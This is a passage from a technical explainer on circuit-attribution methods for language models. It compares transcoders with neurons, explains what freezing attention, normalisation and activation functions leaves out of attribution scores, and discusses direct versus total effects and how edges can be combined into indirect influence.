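Transcoders find some concepts that single neurons don't represent separately. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair in Gemma 3 4B, then looked at the text that activated each most. The text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such concepts as separate units. A transcoder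 can learn a clear feature for a word pair because the feature helps with reconstruction, even if the model handles the pair with many neurons that also do other things.

### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | Training needed | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised model with all neurons | None | No reconstruction error | Neurons can have several meanings |
| Sparsified neurons with a correction | A small linear map per layer | Low KL divergence from the original | Misses narrow concepts such as word pairs |
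| Per-layer transcoders | A wide layer for every MLP | Available for many open models | Long chains of similar features |
| Cross-layer transcoder | All layers together | Shorter graphs | Expensive, and can merge steps that the model takes separately |

For most people, availability will limit the choice of transcoder. The circuit-tracer library lists per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. Its list of cross-layer transcoders is shorter, covering Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI.

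A cross-layer transcoder has about $L/2$ times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, where $L$ is the number of layers. Training one is still feasible for a small model. Draye and colleagues trained one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B, with more features and more training text. They also found that cross-layer transcoders perform at least as well as per-layer ones for the same training compute, because they need fewer features.

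Neurons are the better starting point for finding which parts of the original network matter. They need no training, and the sparse circuits that Arora and colleagues found with RelP show that they can be sufficient. Transcoders are more useful for studying a specific concept that no neuron represents separately, or when the neurons in a circuit are too hard to interpret. It then helps to compute the replacement score on the prompts under study, since the average on other text may be good even when the graph for these prompts is mostly error nodes. Comparing the top features with the neurons they resemble also takes little compute, because it requires only the weights.

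## What freezing attention, normalisation and activation functions does to the scores

Linearised models and transcoder graphs treat attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants. Linearised models also treat part of each activation function as constant. A component's score therefore leaves out any influence it has by changing these factors. The size and direction of the error depend on the factor and the task.

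### Why researchers freeze these factors

Ameisen and colleagues argue that attribution is only well defined when the interactions between features are linear. A feature's input is then a sum with one term per source, so there are no joint effects to divide among the sources. Freezing attention also lets researchers study what each head moves between positions separately from why it attends where it does. The first depends on the head's value and output matrices (its OV circuit), and the second on its query and key matrices (its QK circuit).

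*RelP* gives two other reasons for freezing: ordinary gradients are noisy in deep networks, and freezing restores conservation. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, also freeze normalisation, for a causal reason. Removing one component usually shrinks the denominator, which amplifies all the others and hides some of the removal's effect. But they don't freeze attention weights, because they think doing so discards potentially crucial information.

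Freezing attention remains common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, freezes it for tractability and acknowledges that its graphs show where information flows but not why the model attends where it does.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Suppose an attention head can attend to two positions, with values 1 and 0. When the two attention scores are equal, the output is 0.50. If an earlier component changes the first key so that its attention score rises by 2, the output rises to 0.88. The ordinary gradient gives that component an attribution of +0.50, which is larger than the actual change of 0.38 but still shows that the component has an effect. With frozen attention weights, its attribution is zero, as it is for every component that acts only through queries and keys, however large its effect.

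If a component also changes values, freezing attention can make its estimated effect too small or too large. Suppose the component raises the first value from 0.5 to 1 and the score difference from 0 to 2. Removing it lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.25, a change of −0.63. The frozen model predicts only −0.44 because it leaves out the shift in attention. If the component instead lowers the score difference from 2 to 0 while raising the value, removing it changes the output by only −0.06, but the frozen model predicts −0.25.

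The IOI circuit depends heavily on such effects. Wang and colleagues found that some heads change the queries of later heads, which then attend less to the repeated name and copy the other one. Freezing attention leaves this effect out of the earlier heads' scores. This may be one reason *RelP* reports smaller gains over attribution patching for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

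In transcoder graphs, the omission can remove the whole explanation, and Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

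It is therefore a warning sign when an explanation only points to an earlier copy of the answer, or when a word that should matter has almost no influence in the graph. For example, when the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

A more direct check is to patch a component twice, once as usual and once with all attention weights held at their clean values. The difference between the two results is the effect that runs through changes in the attention weights. The same test works for normalisation denominators and activation gates.

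Freezing attention may add little error on some tasks. Yao and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B, MLPs carry the signal for subject-verb agreement from layer to layer, and ablating self-attention has a negligible effect on agreement. This can't apply to all attention, because some head must bring the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. But if that head attends to the subject on both prompts, its attention weights hardly change, and freezing them adds little error.

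### Long-distance attribution

Even with frozen attention, a backward pass can trace content between distant positions. *ADAG* measured how far content travels in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 MLP neurons per layer, found the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and used RelP to divide each activation among the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. They also identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the actual next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position more than half of the time.

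This suggests that a neuron's immediate context is often not enough to describe its role. But the distances show only where the content came from. A word gets no score for causing a head to attend elsewhere.

Freezing attention may also help explain why most of the attribution in later layers goes to the token at the start of the text. Heads often attend to this token when nothing else matches their query. Attribution with frozen attention then assigns the head's output to the start token and none of it to the words that didn't match. Leaving the start token out of the analysis makes the remaining scores easier to read but doesn't recover the influence of those words.

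### Tracing attention scores through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the frozen graph and add a separate explanation of the attention scores. Apart from a constant scale, a head's score before the softmax is

$$s=\mathbf x_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf x_k ,$$

where $\mathbf x_q$ and $\mathbf x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Sparse autoencoders rewrite the two streams as sums of features, $\mathbf x_q=\sum_i a_i\mathbf u_i$ and $\mathbf x_k=\sum_j b_j\mathbf v_j$. Substituting these gives one term for each pair:

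$$s=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\;\mathbf u_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf v_j .$$

The terms add up exactly to the score when biases and reconstruction errors are included as extra entries. Any normalisation step before the queries and keys has to be linearised first. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys also need a matrix that depends on the two positions.

With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, so a researcher needs to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues compute a "head loading" for every edge between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer. For head $h$, it is

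$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(\mathbf v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\,\mathbf v_s\big)\,A^h_{ts},$$

where $\mathbf v_s$ and $\mathbf v_t$ are the features' decoder vectors, $a_s$ and $a_t$ their activations, and $A^h_{ts}$ the attention weight between their positions. The loading shows how much of the edge passes through that head.

Tracing an edge through attention heads is difficult in transcoder graphs because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. Kamath and colleagues therefore place autoencoder features in the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

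On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues used this method to find that the relevant heads combine a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the keys of selected heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that later heads compensate by attending to "Sally" when their attention isn't frozen.

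Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red, yet the two answers can appear to have the same cause. In both cases, features at "banana" feed into the features that produce the answer, and nothing about them makes clear why the answers differ. The difference lies in which attention heads carry the information, as one set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

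For the multiple-choice question, the method found that heads attend to an option because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. Steering these features supported this explanation. It is still unclear how the model computes these features, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other positions.

The main limitation is that the terms break down each score before the softmax, while the weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose a head splits its attention between two names, Sally and Tom. A match between "a name comes next" and "first name" adds 6 to both scores, and a match between "aunt" and "name of an aunt" adds 2 to Sally's score only. The scores are 8 and 6, so Sally gets a weight of 0.88. Removing the larger term from both scores leaves that weight at 0.88, while removing the smaller term lowers it to 0.50. It is therefore better to compare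 a position's terms with those of its competitors than to rank them all by size. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find important competing effects.

Similar tools exist for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs in which sparse features trained by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replace both attention and MLPs. For each attention feature, the site lists the single features and pairs of features that contribute most to where that feature attends.

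### Tracing the attention weight in the original model

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the weight after the softmax instead of the score before it. Their method, ACC++, works on the original model and needs one forward pass, with no trained features or counterfactual prompt. It starts from components with a direct effect on the answer's logit. For each head it reaches, and each pair of positions where that head attends strongly, it

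1. uses a singular value decomposition to split the head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side;
2. splits the output of every earlier component along these directions, which gives a list of candidate signals;
3. ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients;
4. removes the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each, until the weight falls below a threshold.

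The signals it had to remove become edges in the circuit, and the procedure continues from the heads that wrote them. Because the softmax includes all positions, a signal that adds the same amount to every score gets no credit. This avoids the problem in the Sally and Tom example.

ACC++ finds much smaller circuits than ACC, an earlier version that replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. On IOI, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues conclude that many of the components ACC found were spurious. It is uncertain how much of the reduction comes from handling the softmax differently, because ACC++ also defines its candidate signals more narrowly.

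ACC++ can show differences between prompts that a list of heads would not reveal. In GPT-2 small, the same head copies the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence, but quite different signals direct its attention in the two cases. When the correct name comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

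An ACC++ edge into a head explains only why the head attends to a position, and RelP traces only where the content the head moves came from, so the two methods complement each other. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Its threshold is a heuristic, and its stopping rule concerns individual attention weights, so a small circuit still needs a separate faithfulness test. Signals are also harder to interpret in the largest model tested. Using descriptions written and judged by language models, Franco and colleagues counted 63% of signals as interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

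### Restoring the gradient through the softmax

Unfreezing the attention weights gives queries and keys a gradient again. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the ordinary softmax derivative to pass attribution back along separate query and key paths. Using that derivative also brings back the saturation error.

Edin and colleagues identify a further problem, which they call attention self-repair. Write $A_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$, $s_j$ for its score and $g_j=\partial m/\partial A_j$ for the gradient at the weight. The gradient at the score is then

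$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j}=A_j\sum_k A_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

If all the positions with substantial weight contribute similar content, the differences $g_j-g_k$ between them are near zero, and so is the gradient.

If three positions have scores 5, 5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, the first two weights are both 0.498 and the output is 0.997. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the output by only 0.003, because nearly all of its weight moves to the second position. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces it by 0.33. Activation patching on either score alone would also find almost no effect, so in this case the small gradient correctly indicates a small patching effect, but both methods miss the redundancy between the first two positions.

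Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which estimates the joint effect. In the backward pass, it divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax. This raises the third weight in the example from 0.003 to 0.039, so the comparison with different content counts much more. GIM also freezes the normalisation denominators and halves the gradient at products, including the product of queries and keys.

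On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM clearly beat the other methods tested in faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes on every task and model except IOI in GPT-2, where it lost narrowly. Its average was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.93 for EAP. Averages can exceed 1 because circuits can leave out components that oppose the answer. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance from a faithfulness of 1, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG, so its advantage seems to come from separating helpful components from harmful ones rather than from reproducing the model's behaviour more closely.

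The adjusted softmax is probably not the main reason for the improvement. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's three changes one at a time and tested the resulting input-token scores for comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence drops after removing the highest-scoring tokens. Higher is better. For Llama-3.2 1B on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question dataset, the full method scored 0.69. It scored 0.68 without the adjusted softmax, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without frozen normalisation. Other models and datasets mostly show the same pattern. None of these versions freezes attention, so the experiment doesn't show how much GIM gains from including queries and keys.

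The joint effect is the right quantity when an intervention changes all the interacting attention scores together. GIM assumes that upstream changes do this, an assumption Edin and colleagues themselves call naive. If a component changes only one of two redundant keys, its true effect is close to zero, and GIM will overstate it. Tests of GIM scores should therefore patch groups of components as well as single ones.

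Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Most query–key pairs then have exactly zero attribution and can be skipped. Covering 90% of the total attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. The resulting circuit describes the retrained model, so a researcher interested in the original would have to test it there as well.

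### What frozen normalisation leaves out

RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by 3.54, which gives a second output of 1.13. Replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the denominator to 2.83 and raises the second output to 1.41. The frozen version keeps the old denominator, so it predicts no change in the second output. The original gradient predicts a rise of 0.41, which is too large but closer to the true rise of 0.28 than the frozen version's zero.

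To get the error in general, suppose the metric is $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r/\sigma$, where $\mathbf r$ is the residual stream, $\sigma$ the denominator and $\mathbf w$ a fixed vector. Removing a component's output $\mathbf c$ changes the denominator to $\sigma'$. The true change in the metric minus the frozen estimate is

$$\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf r-\mathbf c)\left(\frac1{\sigma'}-\frac1\sigma\right).$$

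The first factor is what the rest of the residual stream contributes to the metric, and the second is positive if removing the component shortens the stream. When the rest of the stream supports the answer and removing the component shortens the stream, the frozen model overstates the loss from removing a helpful component and understates the gain from removing one that opposes the answer. Both errors reverse if removing the component lengthens the stream.

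*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) measured this error for the last normalisation step of GPT-2 small. It compared each attention head's true direct effect on the correct token's logit, found by removing the head's output, with the estimate from a frozen denominator. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effects, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The error may be smaller for a logit difference, because anything the rest of the stream adds equally to both logits cancels in the formula above.

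They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed number in place of each denominator. This necessarily eliminated the error in direct effects. Surprisingly, it didn't make attribution patching on the residual stream any more accurate when they tested GPT-2 small on 480 IOI prompts. Nanda had identified normalisation as a major cause of errors there, but this result suggests that most of them come from other nonlinear steps. Freezing normalisation alone may therefore improve the scores less than the earlier two-dimensional example suggests.

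Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the normalisation denominator. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large weights but affect all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the model without normalisation. With normalisation frozen, such a neuron would score close to zero on a logit difference, even though it can enlarge or shrink that difference by rescaling the whole residual stream.

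For direct effects through the last normalisation step, one can avoid freezing the denominator by subtracting the component's output from the final residual stream, normalising again and reading off the new logits. This needs no further run of the model. For earlier steps, one can compare scores with and without the frozen denominator and patch the components whose scores differ most. Freezing is most likely to affect components whose output makes up a large share of the residual stream.

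Researchers can also study the versions of GPT-2 without normalisation. These models' loss on a filtered test set was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's, but their internals are not identical to those of the original models.

Despite these errors, freezing normalisation often helps. It was one of the two changes that mattered most in the GIM experiment. Qwen-2.5 3B was a partial exception. For this model, comprehensiveness was the same or better without freezing normalisation on all six datasets, although another measure of the scores usually got worse.

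### What frozen activation gates leave out

For GELU, the frozen factor is the cumulative normal distribution evaluated at the clean input, so it no longer changes with the input. This affects the scores of earlier components that act through the neuron, but not the neuron's own score, which depends only on what happens after its activation.

At an input of −1, the frozen coefficient is +0.159, but the true derivative is −0.083. The table compares their predictions for four patches.

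| Change in input | True change in output | Frozen gate | Original gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.9 | −0.007 | +0.016 | −0.008 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.159 | +0.159 | −0.083 |
| −1 to +1 | +1.000 | +0.317 | −0.167 |
| −1 to −2 | +0.113 | −0.159 | +0.083 |

Freezing the gate gives the right sign when the patch turns the neuron on, and the exact effect when the patch sets the input to zero. The original gradient gives the right sign for the small change and for the patch to −2. Neither is better in every case, and both greatly underestimate the largest effect.

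The signs disagree because the frozen coefficient is always positive, between 0 and 1, but slightly raising an input that is below about −0.75 lowers GELU's output. For positive inputs, the frozen coefficient has the right sign but is too low for small changes. At +1, for example, it is 0.84, while the derivative is 1.08.

The gap between the two coefficients is never more than 0.24 for GELU or 0.22 for SiLU, so it matters little for a strongly active neuron, where both are close to 1. It matters more for neurons with small negative inputs, where the two coefficients can have opposite signs. Each of these neurons may contribute little, but the errors can add up if a component acts through many of them.

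If the scores are to estimate patching, the two forward passes already contain the information needed to find the neurons at risk. These are the neurons whose input is below −0.75 on the clean prompt and substantially different on the counterfactual one. For them, a researcher can replace the frozen coefficient with the slope between the two inputs,

$$\frac{\operatorname{GELU}(x')-\operatorname{GELU}(x)}{x'-x}.$$

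This gives +0.50 for the change from −1 to +1 and −0.11 for the change from −1 to −2, which reproduces both outputs exactly. But it is exact only if the patch moves the neuron's input all the way to its counterfactual value, and a single upstream component usually moves it only part of the way. For an edge into a neuron, recomputing the activation function for that one component's change is more accurate, as Kramár and colleagues suggest.

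## Choosing between direct and total effects

Gradients can flow back through every MLP even when attention weights, normalisation denominators and activation gates are frozen. If a researcher allows this, a component's score estimates its total effect. Blocking the gradient at each MLP with another stop-gradient makes the score estimate a direct effect instead, which includes effects through attention heads but excludes those through later MLPs.

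The choice between direct and total effects can reverse a ranking. Suppose a component has activation $a=1$, a later neuron computes $m=2a$, and the output is $y=a+3m=7$. If the gradient passes through $m$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $1+3\times2=7$. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives a score of 7 for $a$ and 6 for $m$. These add up to 13 because the 6 units that reach the output through $m$ count towards both scores. If the gradient stops at $m$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1, and the scores are 1 for $a$ and 6 for $m$.

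| Component | Total-effect score | Direct-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 7 | 1 |
| $m$ | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 13 | 7 |

The direct scores add up to the output, but the direct score for $a$ omits most of its effect. The total score measures how much the output would change if one removed the component and let the rest of the network respond. Setting $a$ to zero also sets $m$ to zero, so the output falls from 7 to 0. The direct score measures how much the component itself adds to the output while the other scored components keep their values. With $m$ held at 2, removing $a$ lowers the output only to 6.

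In a deep network, total scores tend to favour early components because they include the effects of everything later layers compute from those components' outputs. Direct scores favour late components, and a component that acts only through later MLPs has a direct score of zero.

### Where to put the stop-gradient

In the code for the linearised model, computing direct scores for neurons only requires calling `gated_mlp(r.detach())` instead of `gated_mlp(r)` in every layer. Detaching the input blocks all routes through the MLP, but the MLP's own neurons still receive a gradient from the output, so one backward pass scores the neurons in all layers. (If the model's weights don't require gradients, `h` has to be marked as requiring one.) Yao and colleagues instead detach the outputs of all other MLPs while scoring one layer, which gives the same scores but needs a separate pass for each layer.

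The backward pass for an edge between two neurons starts at the target neuron, so the target's own MLP must keep its input attached while all other MLPs stay detached. Each target needs its own pass, so a graph with 1,000 neurons needs about 1,000 passes per prompt. Arora and colleagues run these passes one after another and acknowledge that this uses the hardware poorly.

MLPs are the right place to stop the gradient only if the graph's nodes are inside MLPs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model, including those in attention, into simple parts and draw graphs between the parts. An ordinary derivative would mix direct and indirect routes between two parts, so they stop the gradient at every part except the source. In other graphs too, the gradient should stop at every node except the source and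 pass through everything that isn't a node. For example, if both attention heads and neurons are nodes, the gradient for an edge between two neurons should also stop at the heads.

### Why edges should be direct

In the chain, a total-effect edge from $a$ to $y$ has a weight of 7. The graph also contains the path from $a$ through $m$ to $y$, so 6 of those units are counted twice, in the edge and along the path. The edge is also misleading for pruning, because if a researcher keeps it as the strongest edge and removes $m$, the output falls to 1. Direct edges separate the two routes, with a weight of 1 for the edge from $a$ to $y$ and 6 for the edge from $m$ to $y$.

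Direct edges also avoid some approximation errors. A total-effect edge can cross several gated MLPs, each with a frozen gate and a halved gradient, while a direct edge crosses only the one that contains its target.

To compare edges into different targets, Arora and colleagues convert each weight into an "attribution flow". For a source with activation $v_s$ and a target with activation $v_t$, the flow is

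$$F_{s\to t}=\frac{v_s\,\partial v_t/\partial v_s}{v_t}\,S_t ,$$

where $S_t$ is the target's score for the metric. The fraction is the source's share of the target's activation, and the score shows how much that activation matters. Taking the share also avoids confusion over signs, since a gated neuron can have a negative activation and still support the answer.

In the chain, $a$ supplies all of $m$'s activation and $m$ has a score of 6, so the flow from $a$ to $m$ is 6. The direct flow from $a$ to the output is 1, and the two flows add up to 7, the total score of $a$. The flows out of a node add up to its score in any linearised model when the edges measure direct effects, the node scores measure total effects and the graph includes all the neurons. This is a good reason to combine direct edge scores with total node scores, as Arora and colleagues do when they trace how Llama answers the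 question about Dallas.

Flows along a path should not be added up. The edges from $a$ to $m$ and from $m$ to $y$ each have a flow of 6, but they carry the same 6 units, so cutting either edge or both lowers the output by 6. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction of two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, and notes that patching a downstream edge can overwrite the effect of an upstream one. In this chain, the interaction is $-6 - (-6 - 6) = +6$.

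### The edge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested whether stopping the gradient improves edge scores, using subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. To limit the computation, they first selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. They then scored the edges by

- integrated gradients with ten steps;
- RelP with the gradient passing through intermediate MLPs;
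- RelP with the gradient stopped at intermediate MLPs.

For each method, they kept the edges with the largest scores and removed any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges. RelP with stopped gradients did better than both alternatives on faithfulness and completeness. It reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges, which they describe as a tenth of the candidates. (A tenth of 500,000 would be 50,000, so these figures don't quite fit together.)

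The difference between the two RelP versions is more useful than the comparison with integrated gradients, because the two versions differ only in where they stop, while integrated gradients also treats nonlinear steps differently. The paper calls its integrated gradients method IG-inputs, but the formula it gives varies the source neuron's own activation, as IG-activations does, so it is unclear which form was used.

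The experiment tests the edges only indirectly. As described, the evaluation replaces the activations of excluded neurons with their averages, so an edge can affect the result only by keeping its two neurons in the circuit. A direct test would remove one neuron's influence on another while leaving both in the circuit.

The number of edges is also large. In an earlier experiment on the same task, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their total effects and reached near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 of them. Even if every pair of those neurons were connected, there would be only 19,900 edges. The comparison is loose because that experiment computed its scores from counterfactual prompts, whereas the edge formulas use a zero baseline. Still, someone who only needs a small set of neurons would do better to rank the neurons themselves.

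### Why node scores are a harder choice

Double counting is a weaker argument against total effects when the scores are for nodes. A list of node scores doesn't include paths, and a circuit needs every node in a chain to work. Suppose a researcher keeps every component that scores at least 2 and sets the rest to zero. Because total scores double count, they keep both $a$ and $m$, and the output stays at 7. Direct scores keep only $m$, which then receives nothing from $a$, and the output falls to 0.

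Since activation patching also measures total effects, they are the natural choice for deciding which neurons to patch or steer.

However, estimating a total effect involves more approximated steps, and large effects with opposite signs can cancel, a problem GradDrop addresses. Direct scoring would still find a neuron with a large direct effect even if later layers cancelled that effect.

Yao and colleagues also stop the gradient for node scores, but they consider no option clearly unbiased. They acknowledge that their scores underweight neurons that depend on later MLPs, while total scores can credit both an upstream and a downstream neuron for the same effect. In Pythia-1B, the choice changed the broader ranking but not their conclusions. On a new task, it helps to compute both sets of scores and patch the neurons whose ranks differ most. A neuron with a high total score and a low direct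 score probably acts through later MLPs, while a high direct score and a low total score suggest that later MLPs counteract the neuron.

Total effects are also better for describing what an early neuron does. *ADAG* gives each neuron a profile of how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token, and groups neurons whose profiles are similar in both respects. With direct effects only, an early neuron that acts through later MLPs could appear to contribute nothing to the output.

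Scores can include indirect effects and still add up to the output if a rule divides the shared credit. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) does this for variables with known causal links. It has separate terms for direct effects and for effects through one or two intermediate variables, and the last term also includes any longer routes. The scores therefore add up exactly to the change in the output, however many steps the method tracks separately. But a variable's share need not equal the effect of removing it, so these scores would not replace total effects for choosing what to patch.

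### Combining direct edges into indirect influence

Direct edges lose no information about total effects in a fully linear model, because one can add up the paths. In the chain, the direct derivatives are 2 from $a$ to $m$, 3 from $m$ to $y$ and 1 from $a$ to $y$. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives $2\times3+1=7$, the total derivative. For a whole graph, let $W$ be the matrix of direct derivatives. The sum over all paths is

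$$W+W^2+W^3+\dots=(I-W)^{-1}-I .$$

The influence matrix that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune attribution graphs has the same form, but with absolute, normalised weights. In the chain, $m$ gets all of its input from $a$, while $y$ gets 1/7 from $a$ and 6/7 from $m$. The influence of $a$ on $y$ is therefore $1/7+6/7=1$, and the influence of $m$ is 6/7. These influences equal the total scores divided by the output.

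This agreement fails when routes have opposite signs. If the output were $y=-5a+3m=1$, removing $a$ would change it by −1, but removing $m$ would change it by −6. The absolute weights into $y$ are 5 and 6, so $a$ has an influence of $5/11+6/11=1$ and $m$ has an influence of 6/11. The influence scores rank $a$ first, although removing $m$ has six times the effect.

Errors can also compound along paths. On a five-step path, the product is about 2.5 times too large if every edge is 20% too large, and about a third of its true value if every edge is 20% too small. Scaling each node's inputs to add up to 1 keeps the influence from growing without limit, but an edge with the wrong share still distorts every path through it.

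Error nodes cause a further loss because they have no inputs, so influence can't be traced back through them. If they supply 10% of the input at every step, only 59% of the influence along a five-step path can be traced to the prompt. This probably explains why per-layer transcoders scored almost as well as the cross-layer transcoder on graph completeness but much worse on the replacement score, which requires a full path back. For a rough check, suppose completeness is the share of influence that survives each step. With the average path lengths given earlier, the replacement score would be $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ for the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$ for the per-layer transcoders. The reported scores were 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

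Despite these problems, indirect influence is a better guide to importance than direct edges alone. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how far the output distribution moved. A feature's influence on the logits predicted this shift better than its direct edges to the logits did. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph gets the sign of an effect right.

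Predictions across many layers are less reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original network and the local replacement model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The changes diverged much more in size than in direction, and the researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause.

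Double counting can also affect an intervention. Suppose a cross-layer feature writes 2 to one MLP's output and 6 to the next, and in the original network the second MLP produces its 6 in response to the first one's 2. If a researcher adds both contributions to the running model, the second MLP still produces its own 6, so the total at its output is 12 instead of 6. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer. The result depends on which layer they choose.

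### Transcoder adapters

Sometimes routes through MLPs belong inside an edge. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* studies what changes when further training turns a base model into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. Its replacement model keeps the reasoning model's attention layers but gives each layer the base model's MLP, with a small transcoder in parallel:

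$$\mathbf r_{\text{new}}=\mathbf r+\operatorname{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf r)+T(\mathbf r).$$

The transcoder $T$, called an adapter, learns only the difference between the two models' MLPs. The attribution graph's nodes are adapter features, token embeddings and logits. The base MLPs are not nodes, so the gradient passes through them. Each edge therefore includes both direct paths and paths through base-model neurons.

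In the chain, $a$ and $y$ are nodes, but $m$ is part of the base model. The edge from $a$ to $y$ should therefore have a weight of 7, since no other path in the graph counts the contribution through $m$. Stopping the gradient at $m$ would reduce the weight to 1 and omit that contribution.

In the main example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reaches the correct answer to a maths problem, 70, but its most likely next token is "Wait". The graph attributes this mainly to adapter features that promote words of hesitation. These depend on a few features active on the prompt's formatting, and otherwise mostly on token embeddings, whose influence passes through the base model. The graph shows no meaningful attribution from "70" and no adapter feature that seems to check the answer.

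Interventions support a causal role for these features. Removing about 5,600 of them, or 2.5% of the adapter's total, lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved response length. In a version with only the base MLPs, adding just the hesitation features gave a frequency of 1.5, and adding just the formatting features gave 0.2, but adding both restored the full rate. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses.

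These edges can't show what happens inside the base model. An edge from a token to a hesitation feature could contain many steps, including a check of the answer, and the paper leaves open whether the base MLPs perform such a check. The lack of attribution from "70" doesn't rule it out, because RelP would miss any effect the token has through attention weights. Looking for the check would require adding base-model neurons to the graph as nodes and stopping the gradient at them.

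## Testing the scores against interventions on the original network

An attribution score predicts the effect of changing part of the original network, so testing it means making that change and measuring the result. A test inside a replacement model would find little except coding mistakes, because the gradients already describe that model's responses almost perfectly.

Researchers use four kinds of check. They correlate the scores with activation patching results, separately ablate the circuit and everything outside it, perturb single features, and compare the results with those for random sets of components. Each check misses some errors that another would catch.

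### Correlation with activation patching

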